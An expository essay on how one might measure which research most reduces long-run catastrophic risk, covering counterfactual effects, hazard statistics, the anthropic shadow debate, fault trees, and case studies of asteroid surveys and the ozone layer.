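# Measuring which research most reduces long-run catastrophic risk

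## What measuring the effect of research on catastrophic risk would involve

A global catastrophe is an event that kills or ruins a large part of humanity. Commonly cited examples include nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, extreme climate change and a failure of advanced AI systems. The worst case is an existential catastrophe, which permanently destroys humanity's prospects through extinction or a collapse without recovery. A research field has studied these dangers since about 2000, and governments and foundations fund work that they hope will make a catastrophe less likely, sometimes decades or centuries from now. People in the field disagree about how well anyone can tell whether a given piece of research reduces the risk, and about which research reduces it most.

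Suppose a foundation has two million dollars and must choose between two applications. One team wants to sequence the genetic material in airport sewage to detect new pathogens before hospitals fill. The other wants to develop a test of whether an AI system will behave as safely in use as it did in the laboratory. To determine which project would reduce catastrophic risk more, the foundation would have to know how likely each catastrophe is, how much the new tool would change that likelihood, whether someone else would build the tool anyway, and how long the benefit would last. It would also have to rule out harm, since a test that passes dangerous systems could do more damage than no test because developers would trust it.

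### The quantity

The effect of a project is the probability of catastrophe without it minus the probability with it. With P₀ for the first probability, P₁ for the second and c for the cost:

effect per dollar = (P₀ − P₁) / c

A funder who has more trouble finding people than money can use working hours instead of dollars. Both probabilities must refer to the same catastrophe and the same period. The length of the period matters because a project that only delays a dangerous technology by five years lowers the probability of disaster before 2050 but may not change the probability over three centuries.

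Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, the paper that introduced that term, takes "probability" to mean the best current subjective estimate. For example, some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts this as a real risk at the time, because people can only act on what they know. This makes the effect of research harder to measure, since a study can change the estimate without changing the world. A calculation that rules out ignition lowers the estimate to zero, though the bomb would have behaved the same either way. A team that discovers a new danger raises the estimate, even though its work may be the most useful of all. P₀ and P₁ therefore have to come from the same observer with the same information, and differ only in whether the project goes ahead.

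Each probability depends on a hazard, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is a constant h per year, the probability of catastrophe within n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. For example, a hypothetical hazard of 0.1% a year gives a probability of about 9.5% over a century. Research that cuts this hazard by a tenth for ten years lowers the century's probability by 0.09 of a percentage point. The same cut sustained for the whole century lowers it by 0.91 of a point. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord favours a hazard that varies over time and responds to people's choices, which is more realistic but much harder to estimate.

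The difference P₀ − P₁ is a counterfactual effect: it compares what happens with the research to what would have happened without it. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, remarks that if Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later. Edison's counterfactual contribution was therefore that people had light bulbs sooner. Likewise, if a rival team would have built the sewage monitor three years later, the grant lowers the hazard only for those three years. In the invented example, that reduces the risk by a little under 0.03 of a percentage point, even if airports use the monitor for a hundred years.

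A funder also needs to know the marginal effect of research, which is what the next grant would add to everything others already pay for. A field may have halved a hazard and have no good use for another million dollars. Another may have achieved nothing so far because the rest of its work depends on one missing piece, in which case the next million could reduce risk more than all the earlier funding did.

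Finally, research can raise the risk, in which case P₀ − P₁ is negative. Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers, who were trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice, made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work openly, and other scientists suspected that a similar alteration would make human smallpox deadlier. Work that aims at safety can also backfire. In a list of open questions about the long-term future, the research group Convergence Analysis asks whether work to reduce AI risk might speed up AI development, and whether that would raise the total risk. It also asks about the downsides of work on biological risk.

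### From grant to hazard

The foundation's funding can lower a hazard through a chain of events. The money pays researchers, who produce findings. Other people then use those findings to change what they do, which lowers the hazard, and that reduction may persist or fade. An outsider can observe much of the early part of this chain but very little of the later part.

Budgets and grant records show how much funding research receives, and papers, datasets and tools show what it finds. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic bibliometric review of the field, shows how well findings can be counted. Its search of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, found 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". The review then grouped documents by the references they share and removed groups that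 used the words in another sense, such as the threat an illness poses to one patient, which left 1,105 documents in ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics, governance, and food security after a global shock. Output rose from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, though the yearly figures still include some false positives. About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI. The count is detailed enough to show a dip in 2020, when documents on pandemics increased while the other clusters shrank or stayed level, perhaps because researchers had changed subject.

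A tenfold or fifteenfold rise in papers doesn't show whether catastrophic risk has risen, fallen or stayed the same. When Jehn and colleagues assessed the influence of individual authors, they noted that "there is no unified measure of impact" and used citations and the catalogue's relevance score instead. The works that rank highest on these measures are Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book that introduced the term "global catastrophic risk", and *The Precipice*, in which Ord tries to judge which dangers are greatest. Scholars cite such works for their definitions and overview, and those citations are not evidence that a pandemic has become less likely.

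The count also underrepresents practical work. Jehn and colleagues point out that a study of one specific measure often has no reason to mention the general terms, and that the search missed one of their own papers, on seaweed as food after a nuclear war. It also missed most research on nuclear war, because that literature is older than the vocabulary, and much technical work on AI safety, because researchers post it on online forums. So the documents that are easiest to count tend to be general discussions rather than work that could directly change a hazard.

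Evidence that research has been taken up appears in laws, official reports and company policies, but there is little of it for research on catastrophic risk. According to Jehn and colleagues, many countries do not yet take this research into account in their national risk assessments. The United States is a partial exception, because its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act led the research organisation RAND to assess six groups of hazards, from AI to supervolcanoes. An observer can check such a document's date and references, but it is harder to find out whether officials acted because of the research or used it to support a decision they had already made.

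Anyone with access can check what is done in practice, such as whether airports sequence their sewage every week or whether an AI company held back a system that failed the test. They cannot observe what the airport or the company would have done without the research, so estimating its counterfactual effect still requires a comparison group or an argument.

The next link can't be observed directly. We have no way to measure the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic, and a catastrophe that has never happened has no frequency that could fall. People instead choose an indicator, which statisticians call a surrogate, that can be measured now and stands in for the long-run outcome. For the sewage project it might be the number of days between a first infection and the alarm, and for the AI project the share of planted faults that the test catches. Both can be measured, but the claim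 that the hazard changes with them needs separate support.

The last thing to measure is how long a safeguard's effect persists. Monitoring stops when its budget runs out, and a test that works on this year's AI systems may fail on their successors. Ord argues that averting an existential catastrophe can still have a lasting effect, because such a catastrophe could happen in our time, would rule out any later recovery, and can be prevented by concerted human action. A safeguard that works until the danger passes can therefore have a lasting benefit even if the safeguard itself later disappears. If the danger doesn't pass, however, the benefit lasts only until a later catastrophe occurs.

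A rough estimate of the effect multiplies the chance that the research succeeds, the chance that someone adopts it, the reduction in hazard, and the number of years the reduction lasts. The result is at least as uncertain as the least certain factor. If a funder knows the reduction in hazard only to within a factor of a hundred, and knows everything else exactly, the estimate is also uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Better publication counts would not reduce that uncertainty, because they improve the estimate of a different factor.

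### Where the idea of direction comes from

The idea that the direction of research matters, and that more research is not automatically better, can be traced fairly precisely to Bostrom's 2002 proposal for "differential technological development". He argued that bans on commercially promising technologies are unlikely to hold everywhere, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, this means developing vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics ahead of biological weapons. He wrote that a development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it and gains a lead. The quantity to measure is therefore the difference between the rates of progress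 in beneficial and dangerous technologies, rather than total progress.

The sewage monitor falls clearly within Bostrom's list of defensive tools. The AI test is harder to classify, because a developer who can find faults quickly can also build and sell faster. Bostrom's treatment of AI shows that whether research is judged to raise or lower risk can depend heavily on which technology one thinks should come first. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence among the likelier causes of extinction, but in the same paper he recommended developing superintelligence early because it would help against other dangers, particularly nanotechnology. Someone who thinks AI is the greater danger can accept his whole framework and recommend developing superintelligence later.

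Later writers have tried to make the principle usable for funders. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, suggest that it could inform how governments and philanthropists set research priorities. Applying it requires foresight about what a technology will do and some influence over its timing, both of which they find only "sometimes viable". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* includes technical research that "could, if successful" help reduce existential risk from AI to extremely low levels. Work that raises the general competence of AI systems qualifies only with a coherent plan for applying it to that risk. Because the definition classifies projects by how they are intended to reduce risk, a project can meet it and still have no effect.

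Beckstead applies the matching idea to history as a whole. He defines the world's trajectory as a rough summary of how the future unfolds, including its wealth, technology, culture and happiness over time. Good actions can bring proximate benefits (such as a cured child), speed the world along its existing trajectory, or alter that trajectory. His extreme example of an alteration is preventing an existential catastrophe. Ord expresses the value of an alteration mathematically as the area between the old and new curves of value over time. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead reserves "trajectory change" for lasting improvements other than preventing existential catastrophe. Here, "directional change" means a lasting shift in the probabilities of different long-run futures that makes catastrophe less likely.

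Beckstead doubted that anyone could foresee most trajectory changes. He noted that nobody could have predicted the persistent effects of the life of Jesus. For smaller changes, he therefore looked to indirect means such as better education and better political institutions. But he thought it reasonable to ask in detail which specific existential risks are largest and how to reduce them, so his doubts apply less to the foundation's two applications than to a plan to improve civilisation in general.

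### Sign, ranking and size

The foundation could ask for three things. The easiest is the sign of a project's effect, meaning whether it lowers the risk at all. A ranking of projects is harder because it requires the sign of each project's effect and a comparison of their effects per dollar. The hardest is the size of an effect, such as a reduction in risk of one chance in ten million per million dollars.

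We can rank two projects without estimating the size of their effects when the unknown factors are the same for both and cancel out. For example, two rival methods of sequencing sewage face the same hazard, the same airports and the same years of use. If one costs half as much and detects as well, it is the better choice whatever the yearly chance of a pandemic. If faster detection raised the risk, the order would reverse, so we must establish the sign of the effect first. Almost nothing cancels between the sewage monitor and the AI test, because they address different hazards, depend on different people to act, and will work for different lengths of time. Unless one project is ahead at every link, comparing them requires at least a rough estimate of the size of each effect. This makes comparisons across fields, which large funders face all the time, much harder than comparisons within one.

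It also matters whether a figure is measured or estimated. Measuring means obtaining a value from data, by a procedure that someone else can repeat and that can prove a claim wrong. Estimating, as used here, means supplying the value by judgement. Jehn and colleagues measured the number of documents. Bostrom was estimating when he called it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, a figure he labelled a subjective opinion. Most figures for the effect of research on catastrophic risk combine data for the early links with judgement for the hazard, so the precision of the data can easily make the whole figure seem more accurate than it is.

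People who accept all of this still draw different conclusions. Some think rough estimates are enough, because a funder has to choose anyway and an estimate that is right to within a factor of ten can separate projects that differ by a factor of a thousand. Others trust only measurements of the intermediate steps, such as whether the monitor finds the pathogen and whether airports install it. A third group doubts that even these steps reveal enough about the hazard, and judges researchers by their track record and the quality of their reasoning. The most sceptical think no one can know even whether a project's overall effect is good or bad once all its long-run consequences are counted, which philosophers call cluelessness. Convergence Analysis, which writes for people who want to improve the long-term future, lists "How 'clueless' are we?" as an open question.

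## Why catastrophes cannot simply be counted

A health service can test whether a hand-washing programme prevents infections by starting it in a randomly chosen half of its hospitals and counting infections in all of them. If the hospitals with the programme have clearly fewer infections, the programme is the likely reason. This method needs many similar units, a comparison group without the intervention, and an event common enough to count.

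Research on global catastrophes meets none of these conditions. There is only one world, so we can't compare a world that has the research with one that lacks it. Comparing the years before and after the research doesn't help much, because weapons, travel, medicine and diplomacy change over the same period. The event has never happened, and the worst version would leave nobody to record it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of 67 published probability claims about 13 kinds of hazard, cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions can't be verified by experiment more than once.

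### What fifty quiet years show

Suppose that the yearly hazard of some catastrophe is 0.2%, and that a research programme halves it to 0.1%. Fifty years then pass without a catastrophe. A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly this supports the claim that the programme worked. It is the probability of the observation if the hazard is 0.1%, divided by its probability if the hazard is still 0.2%:

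chance of 50 quiet years at 0.1% = 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951

chance of 50 quiet years at 0.2% = 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.905

likelihood ratio = 0.951 / 0.905 ≈ 1.05

Fifty years without a catastrophe was likely under either hazard rate, so it is almost no evidence for the lower one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be 51% confident in the lower one, and someone who started at 90% should move to 90.4%. Beard and colleagues note that in most sciences the starting belief matters little, because evidence soon outweighs it. For catastrophes, the final estimate depends almost entirely on the starting belief.

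For a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, the number of quiet years n has to satisfy (0.999 / 0.998)ⁿ = 20, which gives

n = ln 20 / ln(0.999 / 0.998) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0010015 ≈ 3,000 years

Even then the test would probably fail, because if the programme worked and the hazard is 0.1% a year, the chance of 3,000 years without a catastrophe is only about 5%. A single catastrophe wouldn't show whether the programme worked either, since it is only twice as likely in any given year under the higher hazard.

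Catastrophes cannot simply be counted because there is only one world to observe. If a thousand Earths had the programme and a thousand did not, there would be about 49 catastrophes in the first group and 95 in the second over fifty years, and the difference would be obvious without statistical analysis.

A record without any events does put an upper limit on a hazard. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the yearly hazard after n years without an event is roughly 3/n. If the hazard h is that high, the chance of n years without an event, (1 − h)ⁿ, is about 5%. For example, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Those 81 years give an upper limit of about 3.7% a year, and a constant hazard of that size would make nuclear war more than 97% likely within a century. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require a record of 3,000 years without nuclear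 war. The rule also assumes that the hazard is constant, which is a simplification.

Natural hazards have a much longer record. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years, so the same rule gives a natural extinction rate below about 0.0015% a year. But that record contains almost no years with nuclear weapons and none with advanced AI, so it is of little use for estimating the dangers that most of the research addresses.

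### Whether survival distorts the record

Some researchers doubt that even the long record is a fair sample, because people can observe only histories in which they survived. This effect is called observation selection. For example, geologists may find traces of an eruption that killed 90% of people, but nobody would be alive to find traces of one that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, use the title phrase for the part of the past that this effect hides, and argue that the effect makes historical frequencies lower than the true rates.

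Their simplest model has two quantities. P is the chance that a giant volcanic eruption occurs in a given period, say a million years, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. By Bayes's rule, the chance that an eruption occurred, given that people are now here to ask, is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the chance of an eruption in a given period is P = 0.5 and the chance of surviving one is Q = 0.1, survivors would find an eruption in about one period in eleven (0.05 / 0.55). The real risk would be 5.5 times the apparent one. This factor is larger for deadlier events and grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For an event that nobody survives, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

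According to the anthropic shadow argument, the bias affects estimates for asteroid impacts, giant eruptions, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares, though less so where evidence comes from beyond the Earth, as with telescope surveys of asteroids. The argument also challenges a well-known reassurance about particle accelerators. The physicists Hut and Rees reasoned that accelerators are very unlikely to trigger a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy the planet, because for 4.5 billion years cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon with more energy than any accelerator can produce. On the anthropic shadow view, the planet's survival cannot support their conclusion, because nobody could have observed any other outcome.

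Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the correction is a mistake. In his example, Jack lives on Earth, where eruptions can end the human line, and Jill lives on Mars, where they can't. Jill studies the Earth's whole history and finds that no eruption wiped out the Earthlings. Because she could have discovered that one had, she can treat the record like a series of coin flips and estimate the chance of an eruption from its frequency. Jack knows everything about the Earth that Jill knows, and also that he is Jack, which has no bearing on volcanoes. He should therefore reach the same estimate, even though he could never have found a fatal eruption in his past.

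The figure of 5.5 comes from a calculation that starts with the true chance of an eruption and derives the record that survivors should expect. A researcher has to infer the chance from the record, and survival itself is then evidence. Suppose the record covers eleven periods with one eruption, which humanity survived, and Q is 0.1 as before. Humanity would have had about a 0.14% chance of lasting eleven periods if the chance of an eruption in each period were one in two, and about a 39% chance if it were one in eleven. Survival alone therefore favours one in eleven by about 280 to 1. Among histories with survivors, a record with one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if the chance is one in two, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. The combined evidence still favours one in eleven by about 72 to 1, the same as if eruptions had posed no threat to humanity's survival.

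Thomas acknowledges that his argument rests on a contested view about when people should match their confidence to known chances. Crisford had argued for a similar conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, but called himself extremely uncertain. Commenting on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about Thomas's paper, Trammell and Finnveden looked for assumptions under which the shadow would still exist. They agreed that it probably does if each observer reasons as a random member of a group that changes over time, such as everyone alive at the same stage of a young civilisation. Neither could find an argument for that choice of group in the 2010 paper. Trammell added that estimating a rate from zero past events always gives too low a figure, but that this is equally true of rain in a place where it has never rained.

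Thomas has the stronger argument, and his reply makes the geological record usable again for natural hazards. But it doesn't lengthen the record for new hazards. Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that we can generally learn little from deep history about human-made dangers.

### Near misses

When catastrophes are too rare to count, researchers can count more common events, such as near misses, which could have become catastrophes but did not. Gordon Woo, whose work Beard and colleagues discuss, recommends adding near misses to the historical record because very rare disasters are likely to be missing from it. Beard and colleagues illustrate this with asteroids of a size that has a 0.4% chance of striking the Earth each year. A century of records would have about a two in three chance of containing no strike, and anyone who then looked only at strikes would underestimate the risk. Including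 asteroids that passed close by would correct the estimate.

Counting near misses works if the analyst knows what share of them become hits. For asteroids, geometry gives the chance that an object crossing a large region of space at random will hit the planet inside it. For false alarms of nuclear attack, somebody has to judge the chance that an alarm leads to war. If there were ten serious alarms in eighty years and each had a 1% chance of leading to war, the hazard from alarms would be 0.125% a year. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 1.25%. Ten alarms without a war may also show either how close the world came to war or how well the safeguards work.

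Near misses are useful for evaluating research because they can be frequent enough to show a change. If false alarms fell from forty a decade to ten after radar software improved, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the hazard would fall in proportion only if the remaining alarms were no more dangerous than before, and officers who rarely see a false alarm may be more likely to believe the next one. Secrecy also distorts the count, so a programme that encouraged honest reporting would increase the number of recorded near misses.

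### Smaller events extrapolated upward

Another approach is to fit a curve to the sizes of smaller disasters of the same type, such as past epidemics, attacks or solar storms, and extend it to sizes nobody has seen. Many analysts use a power law, in which the frequency of events above a given size falls by a constant factor each time the size grows tenfold. According to Beard and colleagues, Millett and Snyder-Beattie did this for deaths from biological attacks and Riley for solar flares, while Bagus assumed that deaths from influenza pandemics follow an exponential distribution, which makes extreme events far rarer than a power law does.

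The estimated rate of extreme events depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose that attacks killing at least 1,000 people occur once a decade, and we want the rate of attacks killing at least a billion, a million times as many. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes attacks about 3.2 times rarer, attacks that large occur once every 10,000 years; if it makes them ten times rarer, they occur once every ten million years. The two curves can look much alike over the small range for which data exist, yet they differ a thousandfold at a billion deaths. When the geophysicist Love compared his own estimate for a severe magnetic storm with Riley's, he could conclude only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

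Extrapolation assumes that large and small events share the same causes, that there is no upper limit on their size, and that past conditions still hold. Manheim, whom Beard and colleagues also cite, doubts that past conditions still hold for pandemics, because air travel, crowded megacities and factory farming may have made outbreaks more dangerous than they used to be. Fouchier argues that laboratory risks may instead be lower than in the past, because safety standards have generally improved.

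The analyst must also decide how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) outlines his reply to the review in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He points out that the probability of an existential catastrophe is the probability that an event exceeds some minimum severity. Beard and colleagues set that minimum at the collapse of civilisation, while other studies set it at extinction. A fitted curve gives a different probability for each threshold. It also measures severity in deaths, but whether civilisation collapses depends on how well the survivors cope as well as on how many people die.

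### Fault trees

Engineers who build reactors and aircraft can't wait for accidents to accumulate either, so they draw fault trees. They put the disaster at the top, write the failures that could cause it underneath, and break down each failure the same way until they reach events whose probabilities they can estimate. An "and" gate joins failures that must all occur to cause the event above them. If those failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An "or" gate joins failures that can each cause the event alone. For two independent failures with probabilities a and b, the probability of that event is then 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

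The risk that a laboratory accident causes a pandemic can be estimated by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. For example, if a worker becomes infected in a given year with probability 0.2%, the infection escapes into the community in 5% of such cases, and one escape in ten causes a pandemic, the risk is one in 100,000 per laboratory per year. This method doesn't require a past pandemic from a laboratory accident, and accident records may cover the early steps. But errors multiply too, so if three probabilities are each too low by a factor of ten, the result is too low by a factor of a thousand. Beard and colleagues report that Lipsitch and Inglesby, and separately Fouchier, used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from experiments that make influenza more transmissible, and that their results differ by a factor of more than ten million.

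Independence is the assumption most likely to mislead. If two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, a tree that treats them as independent predicts that both fail one time in 10,000. If a power cut also disables both one time in 1,000, the true probability is about eleven times higher. A Bayesian network, which links the parts of a system by conditional probabilities, can represent such common causes, but the analyst has to supply probabilities for every link. A tree also leaves out whatever its makers did not think of. For nuclear war, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett mapped the scenarios they considered important for all relevant states, but did not estimate the overall probability.

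Beard and colleagues rated these methods on rigour, on how well they handle uncertainty, on accessibility (how easily a small research group can use them) and on the usefulness of the results:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple chains | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
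| Adapted large-scale models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |

The ratings are informal judgements by three authors, who found no method that does well on every criterion. Baum pointed out that the methods rated as giving better results tend to be harder to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted this but replied that researchers in the field could easily improve on both counts. Of the sources they had reviewed, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to data or a model.

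### The level of a risk and a change in it

These substitutes can give rough estimates of some risks. An analyst who combines a record with no catastrophes, a list of near misses and a fault tree may be able to argue that a hazard is nearer to 0.1% a year than to 10%, which can be enough to show that it deserves attention. Baum adds that people often don't need a number, since an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. But a research grant always has a downside, because the money could have paid for other research. The funder therefore needs to know how much the grant changes the risk.

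Suppose we want a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of a programme having reduced a small yearly hazard. The number of years without a catastrophe that this requires is about 3 divided by the reduction in the yearly hazard. A programme that cuts a yearly hazard of 0.1% by a tenth would need about 30,000 such years. Cutting it by a hundredth would be a remarkable achievement for a single team, and would take about 300,000 years to detect.

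The indirect methods don't close this gap. If a fault tree gives a hazard a probability of 0.1% and could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true value may lie anywhere between 0.01% and 1%, and the team's success would move the central estimate only to 0.099%. Separate assessments before and after the research would differ by far more than that for unrelated reasons. An analyst can avoid this noise by running the same tree twice and changing only the step that the research affects. Halving the probability of one step in a chain of "and" gates halves the result, whatever the other steps are. But the analyst has to supply that halving as an input, and the evidence for it has to come from a study of the step itself.

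## What past research on asteroids, ozone, weapons and pathogens shows

The effects of research are easier to measure in some fields than in others. Astronomers can measure most of the steps between building a telescope and lowering the estimated risk of an asteroid impact. Atmospheric scientists can calculate what unregulated chemicals would have done to the ozone layer, but it is much harder to say how much of that damage any one discovery prevented. Two studies from the 1960s traced weapons and other inventions back to the research behind them and reached opposite conclusions about basic science. After more than a decade of argument, experts still disagree about whether experiments that enhance pathogens make a pandemic more or less likely.

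### Asteroids

The risk of an asteroid impact is unusually easy to measure. The dangerous objects are finite in number and follow well-understood laws of motion, and publishing research about them doesn't affect their paths. After enough observations of an asteroid, astronomers can usually calculate whether it could hit the Earth in the next century. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns asteroids that nobody has found, so astronomers also have to estimate how many of those there are.

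Astronomers can estimate how complete an asteroid catalogue is by checking how often a telescope finds objects already in it. If a survey detects 200 large asteroids and 90 of them are already known, the catalogue is about 45% complete. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) credits Harris and D'Abramo with using this re-detection method. Some asteroids are easier to see than others, which makes the catalogue look more complete than it is. For example, a bright object that often passes close to the Earth is likely to appear in both the old catalogue and the new survey.

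Astronomers can correct for this by simulating a survey. Heinze, Denneau and colleagues (2020), in *NEO Population, Velocity Bias, and Impact Risk from an ATLAS Analysis*, simulated asteroids from their orbits to the pixels of the images taken by ATLAS, a survey that scans the sky for moving objects. If the software recovers one in ten of the simulated asteroids of a given brightness and orbit, each real detection of that kind represents about ten objects. *NEOMOD 2* (2023) estimates the population in each band of brightness from ten years of observations by another survey, Catalina, and divides the number of catalogued asteroids by that estimate to get the catalogue's completeness. Its stated margins of error are somewhat too narrow because they leave out uncertainty about how efficiently Catalina detects asteroids. Converting brightness to size adds more uncertainty, because a small pale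 asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one.

The estimates nevertheless agree fairly well. Grav and Mainzer (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, estimate that about 38% of near-Earth asteroids more than 140 metres across, which could devastate a region, have been found. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) averages several findings to get 46%, and The Washington Times (February 2026) reported a figure of about 40% from Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer. The share found is much lower for smaller asteroids. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) gives about 95% for asteroids around a kilometre across and only 10% for those between 45 and 140 metres.

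To turn these counts into a risk, we also need the chance that an average asteroid hits the Earth. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* simulated five million objects. Three hit the planet, which gives a rate of four in a billion per object per year. With only three hits, the true rate could easily be anywhere from a fifth of that figure to almost three times as high. But the 2016 study of two decades of observations also found a rate of about four in a billion, which makes a large error less likely.

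The table below applies this rate to counts NASA published when the catalogue held 38,893 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes. It has since grown to more than 42,000. The last two columns are multiplications based on the assumption that every asteroid in the catalogue is harmless for the time being.

| Diameter | Found | Estimated still to find | Share found | Yearly chance of impact if none had been found | Yearly chance of impact from those not yet found |
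|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 874 | 50 | 95% | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| Over 140 m | 11,373 | 14,000 | 45% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 18,000 |

Each asteroid discovery changes the assessed risk slightly. Before astronomers find a particular asteroid, they can only assume that its chance of hitting the Earth in the next century is the average for the general population, about four in ten million. Once they have calculated its orbit, that chance nearly always drops to zero, which lowers the total risk, but occasionally the chance rises. According to ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered*, almost 2,000 known asteroids have some chance of hitting the Earth within a hundred years, though most of them are very small and the chance is typically far below 1%.

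These calculations assume that undiscovered asteroids move like the known ones. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* argues that they probably do, unless a bias has escaped notice for the whole history of asteroid discovery. Heinze and colleagues did find a strong bias against small asteroids on tilted or elongated orbits that approach the Earth at high speed. They thought a census of these asteroids was probably not feasible with existing surveys. The remaining risk from the smallest asteroids could therefore be greater than a simple count suggests.

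The fall in assessed risk is an achievement, but the physical risk hasn't changed, because the asteroids were on the same paths before anyone saw them. If one of the 14,000 undiscovered objects is going to hit the Earth in 2070, finding it will raise the assessed risk to nearly 100%, and the impact will still happen unless someone prevents it. Astronomers also can't expect a survey to lower their assessment on average, because before they look, the very likely small reduction is exactly balanced by the tiny chance of a huge increase. A survey therefore reduces the probability of an impact only to the extent that people could act on what it finds.

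Humanity may soon be able to deflect an asteroid that threatens the Earth. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and changed the moon's orbit. But that was a test, and in February 2026 The Washington Times reported that, according to space officials, there was still no way to deflect a threatening asteroid. Without one, early warning could help people evacuate but could not stop the impact.

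The next large survey will come from NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope. In 2005 Congress directed NASA to find 90% of asteroids over 140 metres by 2020, but NASA missed that target by a wide margin. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), the telescope should meet the target within 10 to 12 years of operation. Its estimated cost has risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and its planned launch has slipped from 2026 to 2028. Raising completeness from 45% to 90% means finding about 11,500 more asteroids, which together have a 0.46% chance of hitting Earth within a century. If NASA could deflect half of the asteroids on course to hit, the telescope and the deflection missions together would lower the century's probability of a regional disaster by about 0.23 percentage points. The 50% success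 rate is invented, but every other factor comes from observation or from a model astronomers can check.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone layer. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible.

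Nobody can observe a world in which governments let production of ozone-depleting chemicals continue, but the chemistry is understood well enough to simulate one. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) note in *What would have happened to the ozone layer* that laboratory measurements, observations of the atmosphere and models all support the link between these chemicals and ozone loss. Their simulation of the "world avoided" assumes that production had grown by 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. At each step, the model calculates where winds carry the gases, how much ozone they destroy, how much sunlight the remaining ozone absorbs, and how the resulting change in temperature alters the winds. The effect of regulation is the difference between this run and one in which emissions fall as they did under the treaty.

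The interaction between chemistry and climate would have made the loss far worse than a simple extrapolation suggests. The world would have lost 17% of its ozone by 2020. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere would have stayed roughly constant until about 2053, then collapsed to almost nothing by 2058. According to the summary of *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, a change in circulation would have cooled the air there enough to start the reactions that now cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin would have more than doubled in northern midlatitudes in summer. According to Live Science's *Climate Success Story*, Newman later told a scientific meeting that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

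In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) simulated past years without the treaty, using the weather that actually occurred. They concluded that the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and that a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the unusually cold spring of 2011. This is stronger evidence than a forecast for 2065 in a world without the treaty, which is hard to check. Scientists can run the same model of past years with real emissions and compare the result with satellite measurements of ozone from those years. The run without the treaty then differs from a tested one only in the amount of chlorine and its consequences.

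*It's official*, a blog post about the 2009 simulation, notes that the model leaves out how the extra CFCs, which are also powerful greenhouse gases, would affect sea surface temperature. The simulation also covers little of how more ultraviolet light would alter the chemistry of the lower atmosphere. Neither gap casts much doubt on the main result, since the ozone loss is so large.

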